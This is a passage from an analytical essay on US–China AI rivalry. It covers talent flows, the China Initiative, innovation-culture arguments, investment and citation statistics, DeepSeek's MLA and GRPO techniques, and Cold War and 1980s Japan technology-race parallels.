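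Beijing has also reportedly restricted travel by people it considers valuable. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, some of China's improved retention is involuntary. The restrictions may also hurt China, because researchers who cannot travel miss conferences, and those already abroad may hesitate to return.

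Stories of individual returnees add little to the measurements. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists people from a Nobel laureate to the creator of a plant-identification app. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers returning to China. A list of departures cannot show a trend because it doesn't count the people who stayed or moved the other way. But it can identify people whose departure matters more than a head count would suggest, as Yang's did.

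### The China Initiative

From November 2018 to February 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. The government had reason for concern. Chinese state schemes such as the Thousand Talents Plan paid scientists abroad to bring their expertise to China, and some recipients hid the payments from American agencies funding them. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology from American companies.

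AI companies have been targets too. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A single employee with the right access can do serious damage, and a lab would be reckless to ignore the risk.

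Many of the China Initiative's cases against academics involved no stolen secrets and often accused a scientist of failing to disclose Chinese positions or funding on official forms. A 2021 MIT Technology Review investigation identified 77 cases under the initiative and found that only about a quarter included a charge under the main federal law against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his ties to a Chinese university and the Thousand Talents Plan.

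The prosecutions frightened many scientists who had not been accused of anything. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. An association of Asian American scholars helped run this survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer it, so the figures may be too high for the whole group. Even half that level of fear would be a serious problem for American research.

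Xie and colleagues also used publication records to track scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. Of those who left in 2010, 48% went to China, compared with 67% in 2021. Departures increased after the initiative began, but some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because the pandemic disrupted careers in the same years and Chinese universities were offering better jobs. The study covered all of science, so it does not show how many AI researchers left because of the initiative.

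The evidence suggests that the initiative did not drive out many established AI researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang's group of 100 lived through most of it, and 87 were still in the United States at the end of 2025. Any larger loss would be among students who decided not to come, which is where the American position has weakened most. The share of Chinese graduates working in China rose from 37% in 2019 to 57% in 2022, which is consistent with such an effect, though China's growing industry could also explain it.

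The initiative may have deterred some theft, and there is no good estimate of how much. But the government did not need a programme aimed at one country to prosecute serious cases. Prosecutors used evidence of what Ding had copied to charge him in March 2024, two years after the Justice Department ended the initiative.

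## Does the United States have an innovation culture that China lacks?

Losing foreign researchers would hurt the United States most if it were better than other countries at turning talent into original work. Many Americans believe it is, and argue that the country's innovation culture produces inventions that a state-directed system can only copy.

### The case for an American advantage

The argument is that it is hard to know in advance which research ideas will work, so a country needs many people who can try unusual ideas and fail without ending their careers. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, can lose money on most of them and still profit from one great success. University scientists can spend years on a question that their superiors find pointless, and open immigration lets a country recruit such people from around the world. An official who plans research,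 by contrast, has a reason to back whatever has already worked abroad, because that choice is easy to defend.

If 20 teams each try a different approach, and each approach has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If a ministry puts all 20 teams on the same approach, the chance stays near 5%. On this view, a state-directed system can catch up quickly but will struggle to make breakthroughs first.

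The best-known version of the claim is *Why China Can't Innovate*, a Harvard Business Review article by Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan (2014). They listed old Chinese inventions such as gunpowder, the compass and paper money, and described a common belief that modern China is "largely a land of rule-bound rote learners". They blamed China's institutions more than its people. Harvard Business Review's summary says that China has plenty of entrepreneurs, demand and wealth, but that companies are held back by having to include Communist Party representatives. Brookings' *The Ties that Bind* quotes the article's complaint that state universities leave too many decisions to "too few, too self-important, people." A separate article in The Diplomat, also titled *Why China Can’t Innovate* (2014), argued that China's leaders praised innovation in the abstract while running a system that discouraged it.

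Current defenders emphasize American strengths more than Chinese limitations. AEI's *American Exceptionalism Will Win AI* (2026), by former senator Phil Gramm, credits economic freedom, individual initiative, competitive markets and the world's best talent. Rogan (2026), in *America's capital markets offer the key AI advantage over China*, puts the size of the American investment pool first. This shift makes the claim easier to defend after Kimi K3 but harder to test, because a country can have all these strengths and still lose its lead.

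### Investment, models and papers

Nobody can measure an innovation culture directly, but several of its supposed causes and results can be counted. Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI, and the Chinese investment figure comes from The Next Web (2026).

| Measure | United States | China | What it measures poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | State money, and research that companies fund themselves |
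| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | Whether a model contains a new idea |
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | Quality, and work in other languages than English |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | Influence outside published research |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | Work that companies keep secret |

The widest gap by far is in investment. American companies attracted 23 times as much private money as Chinese ones, but this overstates the difference in total funding. An automated summary attached to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts Chinese government funds at $184 billion for 2000 to 2023, an average of nearly $8 billion a year. If that average is added to China's private total, American private investment is still about 14 times larger, though Chinese state spending has probably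 been above that average lately. The US government also spends on AI, but much less than private investors do. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

Investment figures can also miss important companies. DeepSeek relied on money from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, and had raised no outside capital when it released its V2 model in 2024. Investment is also an input to research. It reflects the returns investors expect, which could be high in a bubble, and much of it pays for data centres rather than new ideas.

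The list of notable models comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author works there, so some count twice. Companies that release many versions also add more to the totals. Stanford HAI attributes 19 of the 2025 models to OpenAI, 12 to Google and 11 to Alibaba. The list keeps changing because Epoch AI adds older models as it finds them. The Next Web reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before, but in Stanford HAI's updated data the counts for all the major countries fell.

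China publishes far more AI research than the United States, and its papers receive more citations in total, but the average American paper is cited roughly one and a half times as often as the average Chinese one. This estimate comes from dividing each country's share of citations by its share of publications, which gives about 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China. The comparison is loose because the database doesn't list a country for 39% of the papers.

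The American lead is smaller among the most influential papers, and it is shrinking. In 2021, 64 of the top 100 papers had American authors and 33 had Chinese ones. Those numbers have since changed to 46 and 41, partly because companies have become more secretive. Industry contributed 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, while its share of notable models kept rising. If an American lab made a discovery as important as the transformer today, it might well not publish it.

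China holds 74.2% of AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Citations are a better guide to importance than patent counts, although they favour older patents, which have had more time to be cited.

*China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (2024), by Renli Wu, Christopher Esposito and James Evans, measures who leads research teams, which is closer to a measure of originality. It used machine learning to identify the leaders of about six million international collaborations across science. It projected that Chinese and American scientists would lead equal numbers of their countries' joint projects by 2027 or 2028, largely because so many Chinese scientists take part. After adjusting for the number of participants, it projected that parity was decades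 away. Leading a team is different from having a new idea, and the study covers all of science, so it is only indirect evidence about innovation in AI.

These counts are evidence against the belief that China does little original research. They also suggest that the typical American paper or patent still has more influence than the typical Chinese one. They cannot show which country is more likely to produce the next major change in how AI works, because such changes are too rare to appear in an annual count.

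### What American labs invented first

Three of the most important steps towards today's models came from American companies. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its main component, attention, lets a model weigh how much each earlier word matters when it processes a new one. From 2018 on, OpenAI developed large-scale pretraining with its GPT models. It trained them to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and found that larger versions could do many tasks they had not been trained for. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

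All three fit the claim well. Each was a risky bet when researchers began it, and Chinese labs took it up after Americans had shown that it worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1.

But "American" inventions build on foreign work. In 2014, researchers in Montreal developed an early form of attention for machine translation. A year later, four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of a network and make it possible to train very deep networks. Every standard transformer uses them. The Beijing team worked in China for an American company, so their invention supports the idea that an open, well-funded laboratory matters, but not that it has to be in America.

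### Two Chinese techniques that others use

DeepSeek's memory-saving technique, MLA (multi-head latent attention), changes how a transformer stores information about the text it has processed. The transformer stores this information so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. For each token, a large model stores many pairs of "keys", which help it find relevant tokens, and "values", which hold the information to retrieve. In a long conversation, these pairs can fill much of a chip's memory.

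MLA stores one short summary of each token instead and works out the keys and values from it when the model needs them:

c = D × h, then key = K × c and value = V × c

Here h is the model's full internal description of the token, c is the much shorter summary, and D, K and V are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. The model keeps only c and a small extra piece that records the token's position. According to the interview in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, this cuts memory use to 5–13% of the usual design's. At 10%, the memory once needed for one long conversation could hold ten, so the same chips can serve more users at a lower price.

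The other technique, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. When a model tries a problem, the training program needs to know whether the attempt was better or worse than expected. A widely used earlier method, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, trains a second model to estimate the expected score. This second model can be about as large as the first, so it takes up a lot of memory and compute. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same problem several times, and the program compares each answer with the rest of the group:

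advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem, and two are correct. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the two correct ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

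Developers outside China have adopted both techniques. The French company Mistral trained its Magistral reasoning model with a version of GRPO and later used MLA in Mistral Large 3, and Nvidia used GRPO to train one of its Nemotron models. ChinaTalk reports that Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied the training set-up from DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models.

These cases refute the strongest form of the claim, that China can only copy, since other countries have adopted Chinese techniques. They are consistent with a weaker form, that China improves on American inventions rather than making the original breakthroughs. MLA is a new kind of attention and GRPO is a simpler version of an American training method, so both improved something that Americans had already made work. In an interview translated by CSET, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo described R1 as fast development "from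 1 to 100" rather than a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" like the transformer, though he thought such development might have the greater impact.

The two kinds of work are harder to separate than the slogan suggests. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights that Keller Jordan and collaborators in the United States had introduced in 2024. Moonshot's version learned twice as much from the same amount of text, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), but training a model with a trillion parameters this way was unstable until the company invented a fix called QK-Clip. Because the two kinds of work overlap like this, Dan Wang (2025), in *2025 letter*, wants to drop the distinction between Western "innovation" and Chinese "scaling". He points out that Bell Labs invented the solar cell, but the solar industry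 eventually moved to China.

### Liang Wenfeng on imitation and confidence

Some of the harshest descriptions of Chinese imitation come from China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in July 2024 that China's real gap with America was the one between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people often cited. Most Chinese developers were then copying the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and building applications on it. Liang estimated that China's best labs needed about four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result, because their model designs and their use of data were each half as efficient.

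"What we lack in innovation is definitely not capital," he said, in ChinaTalk's translation. He thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for original work. For 30 years they had made good money from other people's inventions, so they had no reason to learn. He expected this to change as easy profits disappeared and a few successful examples made original research respectable.

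MLA is his best evidence. A young researcher at DeepSeek was studying how attention had developed and thought of designing an alternative. The company formed a team, which took months to get the idea to work. Anyone at DeepSeek could use its computing cluster without asking permission. This is close to what American writers mean by an innovation culture, and it arose in Hangzhou among people trained in China. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad.

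Liang gave a similar account in a July 2026 meeting, according to leaked minutes. In *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*, Royle (2026) reports his claims that staff generally work no overtime, have no performance targets and can spend half their time as they like. Royle describes the audience as staff, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says they were investors. If so, Liang had a reason to make the company sound special, and his account needs confirmation from employees.

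Even if he described it accurately, DeepSeek is unusual. Many Chinese technology companies have relied on "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, which continued after China outlawed it in 2021. One relaxed laboratory can show that such places are possible in China, but not that they are common. Royle also reports that technology investors in the West now recommend 996 to founders, so the contrast in working habits may be shrinking from both sides.

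Other Chinese researchers still see a difference in attitudes to risk. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that China had many strong researchers but perhaps too few willing to make very risky bets. He said Chinese teams can reproduce a proven method within months, often more efficiently. They are more reluctant to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. Yao's judgement deserves more weight than most general statements about national character, because he has worked in both countries' labs and had little to gain from praising America to that audience.

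### Dozens of firms, price wars and the state

China's AI industry looks more like many separate companies than a single planned effort. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese ones making competitive models. Some are unexpected, such as the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 it was among the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter.

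This variety should favour China only if the companies try different things, as the reasoning about 20 independent teams assumes. If dozens of them follow the same American method, as Yao's remarks suggest many do, they resemble 20 teams working on one approach. Silicon Valley has a milder form of the same problem. Wang calls its movements "herdlike" because its start-ups and investors chase one big technology at a time.

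Competition also reduces the money available for risky work. When DeepSeek cut its price in May 2024 to about one yuan per million tokens, a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs. Liang said that DeepSeek still made a small profit, but that the larger companies had much higher costs and were losing money on subsidies, as Chinese internet firms had done before. Wang thinks companies throughout the Chinese economy compete so fiercely that they wipe out their profits, while large American technology companies mostly keep out of each other's main businesses. Cheap models are good for users and help the technology spread. But Google could afford to let researchers work on the transformer because its search business was so profitable, and few Chinese AI companies have a business that profitable.

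The other common complaint is political control. From 2020 the government cracked down on some of the country's most successful technology companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi and Jack Ma's Ant Financial. According to *Empire of Engineers* (Wang, 2025), Xi Jinping wiped a trillion dollars off their valuations in a few months. Officials wanted to move talent and money from consumer apps into fields such as semiconductors, and they took years to realize how badly they had frightened founders and investors.

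The crackdown did not prevent the rise of the current labs, since DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023. But nobody can count the companies that people decided not to start out of caution. Beijing has since tried to reassure business with a law of April 2025 that promises private companies stronger protection. The Wire China sees the law as a sign of looser state control, but adds that the reforms are at an early stage.

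### Dan Wang's engineers and lawyers

In the best-known recent comparison of the two systems, Wang calls China an "engineering state", whose leaders like to build, and the United States a "lawyerly society", whose elite is good at blocking things. In 2002 all nine members of China's top ruling committee had trained as engineers. Such a government can build power stations quickly, but it also treats people as quantities to adjust, as it did with the one-child policy and the crackdown on technology firms.

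Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (2025) objects that this is a false choice, because law is a crucial feature of American capitalism. Wang has since made a similar point in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), where he argues that America has created so much intellectual property partly because entrepreneurs trust lawyers to protect their inventions and future wealth. By contrast, the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team can never forget what the state did to Jack Ma.

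Wang used to think that the engineering state was better placed to win in the long run, but now he doubts it. His main reason for favouring the United States is China's shortage of compute, which American policy partly created. He estimates the gap at about seven to one and growing, and expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. His other reasons include fear of the state and China's weak economy.

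### Culture, or money, chips and immigrants?

It is hard to tell whether a lab takes risks because of its culture or because it has the resources to do so. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Qwen, spoke at the same conference as Yao and said American labs might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said the American labs put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while delivering products used up most of Alibaba's. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for research, while a Chinese lab has 10 and uses 2. The American lab then has 10 times as much compute in total but 20 times as much for research. A manager with two units will reasonably choose safe projects, whatever the national attitude to failure.

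Lin thought resources were only part of the explanation. He said Americans were very willing to take risks, and that wealthy people had invested in early electric cars even though the roofs leaked and there were fatal accidents, which he believed rich Chinese would not have done. He also said Chinese attitudes were improving. Scarcity, he added, had forced his side to design algorithms and hardware together in ways that rich labs had little reason to try.

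National culture also poorly explains an advantage so concentrated in one state. Companies in California received $218 billion of American private AI investment in 2025, more than three-quarters of the total, though the rest of the country still attracted more than five times as much as China. Wang finds San Francisco unusually open to young people and new ideas, and thinks Boston, New York and Washington pay more attention to pedigree. The habits that people praise as American seem to belong mainly to one region and the people who move there.

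Governments could remove some of that region's main supports more easily than others. Export controls widen the compute gap, but Washington could relax them, or Chinese chipmakers could eventually make them irrelevant. Immigration depends even more directly on policy, and the fall in arrivals shows how fast it can change. American venture capitalists could in principle fund Chinese founders too, but Wang reports that Silicon Valley investors are wondering whether they are still allowed to.

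If the difference were mainly cultural, Chinese labs would keep avoiding risky research even after they had enough chips and money. This prediction has not yet been tested. The nearest cases, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and the hedge-fund-backed DeepSeek, suggest that researchers in China do original work when an employer gives them resources and freedom. But both are exceptions, studied because they succeeded, so they cannot show how most Chinese labs would behave.

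Legal protection would be the hardest support for China to copy. A new law can promise companies more rights, but Wang notes that nobody can sue the Communist Party, so a founder has little recourse if the Party changes its mind. Legal protection probably matters more to people deciding whether to start or invest in a company than to researchers already at work. DeepSeek published MLA and GRPO for anyone to use, and Liang said that the company lost nothing by giving them away and earned respect.

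## Were earlier American alarms about a rival's technology justified?

Americans have feared being overtaken in a decisive technology before. Between 1957 and 1961 many believed that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In the early 1980s some expected Japan to build the first intelligent computers. Neither happened as predicted, so people who think the fear of China is exaggerated often cite these cases. But both alarms were partly sound, and they went wrong for different reasons.

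### The missile gap

The first alarm began with real Soviet achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1959 the American defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

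The evidence for large numbers of missiles was much weaker than the evidence for the rocket. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history that the agency later declassified. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts based their forecasts partly on what Soviet factories could produce. In the main forecast of February 1960, they assumed one missile plant for the low figures and two for the high figures.

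| Date | Actual ICBM launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, analysts wrongly assumed they would deploy it widely. The missile could not stay fueled for long and needed enormous support facilities, so Soviet leaders deployed only a few and waited for a better model.

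Parkinson and Potter write that the official dissents served the short-term interests of the armed services. The Air Force, which ran America's bombers and ICBMs, expected the largest Soviet force, while the Army and Navy expected the smallest. But these interests explain only part of the error. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range the other agencies accepted, and even the lowest figure was far too high.

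The lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force did little to calm the alarm. In spring 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. CIA analysts reasoned that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would have left plenty of signs. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing those signs. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph several suspected sites, ending U-2 flights over Soviet territory. In August, according to the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts still could not positively identify any operational launch site.

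Air Force generals had support in the Senate, including from John F. Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Stuart Symington, who all sought the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his campaign. Official forecasts supported him. In August 1960, the CIA director's preferred estimate was that the Soviets would have 400 ICBMs by mid-1963. The gap helped Kennedy politically, but a candidate with nothing to gain from it could also have believed in it.

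Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap. Corona, the American spy satellite programme, returned its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960 and covered far more ground than spy planes had. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, as the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

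The same document estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The long-range force that politicians in Washington were arguing about barely existed, but American allies did face a large Soviet missile force.

The American build-up continued after the correction. In March 1961 Kennedy had asked Congress to speed up the building of missile submarines and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman ICBMs. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minutemen. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970, though its build-up may partly have been a response to the American one.

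The missile gap shows how poor information can lead a country to overestimate a rival, but it can also lead to underestimates. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

### What Sputnik paid for

The shock of Sputnik also led to spending that proved useful. In 1958 the United States founded the space agency NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later called DARPA, which funded ambitious military research. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and graduate fellowships. In 1962 DARPA opened a computing office that later supported computer graphics, time-sharing (which let many people use one machine at once) and the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet.

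Very little of this depended on the missile forecasts being right. Research and trained scientists would have been valuable however many missiles the Soviets built, whereas the case for 1,000 Minutemen depended much more on the size of the Soviet force. A mistaken alarm can therefore do some good if it leads the government to fund things it would want anyway. The government might have funded some of the research and training without a scare, though probably more slowly.

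### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's government announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, hold conversations and understand speech and pictures. It planned to spend about $450 million, and eight leading companies lent researchers to a new institute in Tokyo. The machines would use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Computers of the time could draw 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second, according to Lehmann-Haupt (1983), a reviewer for The New York Times. The project aimed for 100 million to a billion.

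Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck gave the best-known American warning in a 1983 book. They thought the United States had a lead of two to three years over Japan but was "squandering" it "at the rate of one day per day" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*). In *The fifth generation* (1984), a magazine extract from the book, they argued that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. They wanted an American national laboratory for the same kind of work.

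Their evidence was mostly Japan's published plans, its industrial record and what they saw in Tokyo. Some of what they saw should have made them more cautious. The institute's 40 researchers shared a couple of Apple II computers, a few larger machines and some terminals. Some companies had joined the project only under government pressure and expected it to become an international embarrassment.

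Feigenbaum also had a stake in the American response. He had co-founded Teknowledge, which sold expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists). He suggested to Congress that DARPA, which had long funded his research, could lead the response, and Teknowledge later won work under the resulting programme. He knew the field as well as almost anyone, so his stake was a reason to check his claims rather than dismiss them.

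When John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, visited the institute, he asked who was working on giving computers common sense and learned that nobody was. In his review of the book, McCarthy (1983) expected the Japanese to succeed in building fast machines for logic programming, because that was ordinary engineering. He doubted they would reach their more ambitious goals on time, because these required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He also made fun of talk of a "battle to the death" between two computer industries.

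### The American response

American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium, in January 1983. By 1985 it had 21 members and an annual research budget of nearly $70 million. Congress encouraged such ventures in 1984 by limiting the damages they could face under antitrust law.

The government's largest response was the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence and three military uses for it: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The plan's executive summary cites military need and recent technical advances as reasons for the programme and does not mention Japan.

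In Congress, however, Japan was the most persuasive argument. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and his colleagues had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told Roland and Shiman for their history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002). He said he had gone to Japan to gather material for this purpose. Few people who promote the race argument today have been so frank. Officials also had different information from what they had during the missile gap. In 1983 they had good reason to doubt the threat, but it helped them win money for research they wanted to do anyway.

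### Why neither project produced thinking machines

Japan ended the project in 1992 after spending ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million), according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The project had missed many of its goals. The companies built prototypes but did not put them into production, Tech Monitor reported. A New York Times article reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* attributed this mainly to a change in the computer industry, which had moved away from the path Japan chose in 1982. Ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted special machines for logic. Faster inference also did not give a computer the everyday knowledge it needed to reason about the world, the problem McCarthy had noticed.

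Japan's Fifth Generation Project had some benefits. It trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part of the project was the planning, which brought together Japan's leading experts and shared their conclusions with industry.

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and did not achieve machine intelligence. Japan's Fifth Generation project failed at the same task with less than half the money, though people often cite it as proof that American innovation culture beats state planning. DARPA cancelled its self-driving vehicle and pilot's assistant, and it bought special machines for AI just as researchers were switching to general-purpose ones. Its naval system worked, as did much of its research on speech recognition. Roland and Shiman also report a claim that a logistics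 program used in the 1991 Gulf War repaid all the money spent on AI.

A narrower version of the claim fits the evidence better. The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during those ten years, and Roland and Shiman partly credit private companies, including Microsoft and the makers of chips and computers. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending heavily on AI. Berners-Lee was a British scientist working in Switzerland, so the web is better evidence for letting many people try different ideas than for a specifically American advantage.

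The wider alarm about Japanese industry was largely justified. Japan overtook the United States in car production in 1980, and by the middle of the decade its companies sold most of the world's memory chips. Intel, which had built its early business on memory chips, gave them up in 1985. In response, the government and American chipmakers jointly funded another consortium, Sematech, to slow Japan's advance.

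Japan succeeded where the product already existed and companies could compete by making it more cheaply and reliably. According to an evaluation by Shapiro (1992), the Fifth Generation was an original and very risky project, intended partly to disprove the charge that Japan only used other countries' ideas. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that Japan could only copy. Chinese labs have mostly made proven kinds of AI model cheaper and more efficient, so they resemble Japan's chipmakers more than the Fifth Generation institute. If that comparison holds, Japan's history is less reassuring for American companies than the Fifth Generation's failure suggests.

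### How China today differs

Hatz argues that historical comparisons can be useful even between very different cases, because we can learn from why an old lesson does not apply. One difference is scale. Japan had about half the US population in the early 1980s, while China now has about four times the US population. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) cites a report that China was preparing to spend $295 billion over five years on AI and data centres. That would be about 1,400 times the yearly cost of the Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figure is for a reported plan and covers infrastructure as well as research.

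China is also both a military and a commercial rival, whereas earlier alarms mostly concerned one kind of rivalry or the other. The Soviet Union was a military adversary with a weak computer industry, and Japan was a commercial competitor but a military ally. If the United States underestimates China, it could therefore lose customers and become less secure, while overestimating China could lead to waste like that which followed the missile gap.

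The best reason to take the present alarm more seriously than the earlier ones is that outsiders can test much of the evidence. In 1960 the public could not see the intelligence on Soviet missiles, and in 1983 the Fifth Generation computers did not exist. Today anyone with enough hardware can run the leading Chinese open-weight models, and most estimates put them three to eight months behind the best public American ones. Feigenbaum and McCorduck put the American lead in 1983 at two to three years, several times as long, but that was only a judgement. An error as large as the missile gap is very unlikely for models that independent testers can use.

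Tests of current AI models are much less informative about future capabilities than about present ones. In January 1960 the CIA thought the Soviets had about ten ICBM launchers, which was too high by ten at most, but its forecast for mid-1961 was too high by at least 136. Forecasts of Chinese AI have a similar weakness because they depend on assumptions about future chips, money and research methods that no test of today's models can check.

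Some current facts are also hidden, including unreleased models and the number of advanced chips that Chinese companies have obtained. An analyst who finds no sign of a large secret training programme must decide whether none exists or the search missed it, as the CIA and the Air Force did with missile sites. Satellites make this easier than it was in early 1960, since a very large data centre is hard to hide. They are less useful for finding chips spread across many ordinary buildings or rented abroad.

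## Is China pursuing the same goal as the United States?

The Chinese government's AI targets are mostly about spreading AI through the economy, so its plans give little support to the assumption many Americans now make that China is trying to reach AGI first. But several leading Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI. The missile gap forecasts went wrong partly because American analysts made a similar assumption about the Soviet Union, that it would deploy missiles as fast as it could build them.

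### What the national plans set as targets

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in AI theory by 2025 and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It also called for the core AI industry to grow from over 150 billion yuan in 2020 to over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) in 2030.

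None of these targets mentions AGI. The closest the plan comes is a research aim for systems that combine people and machines, whose learning and reflection should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The plan nevertheless calls AI a new focus of international competition and seeks a first-mover advantage for China. It also admits that the country lacked major original results and high-end chips.

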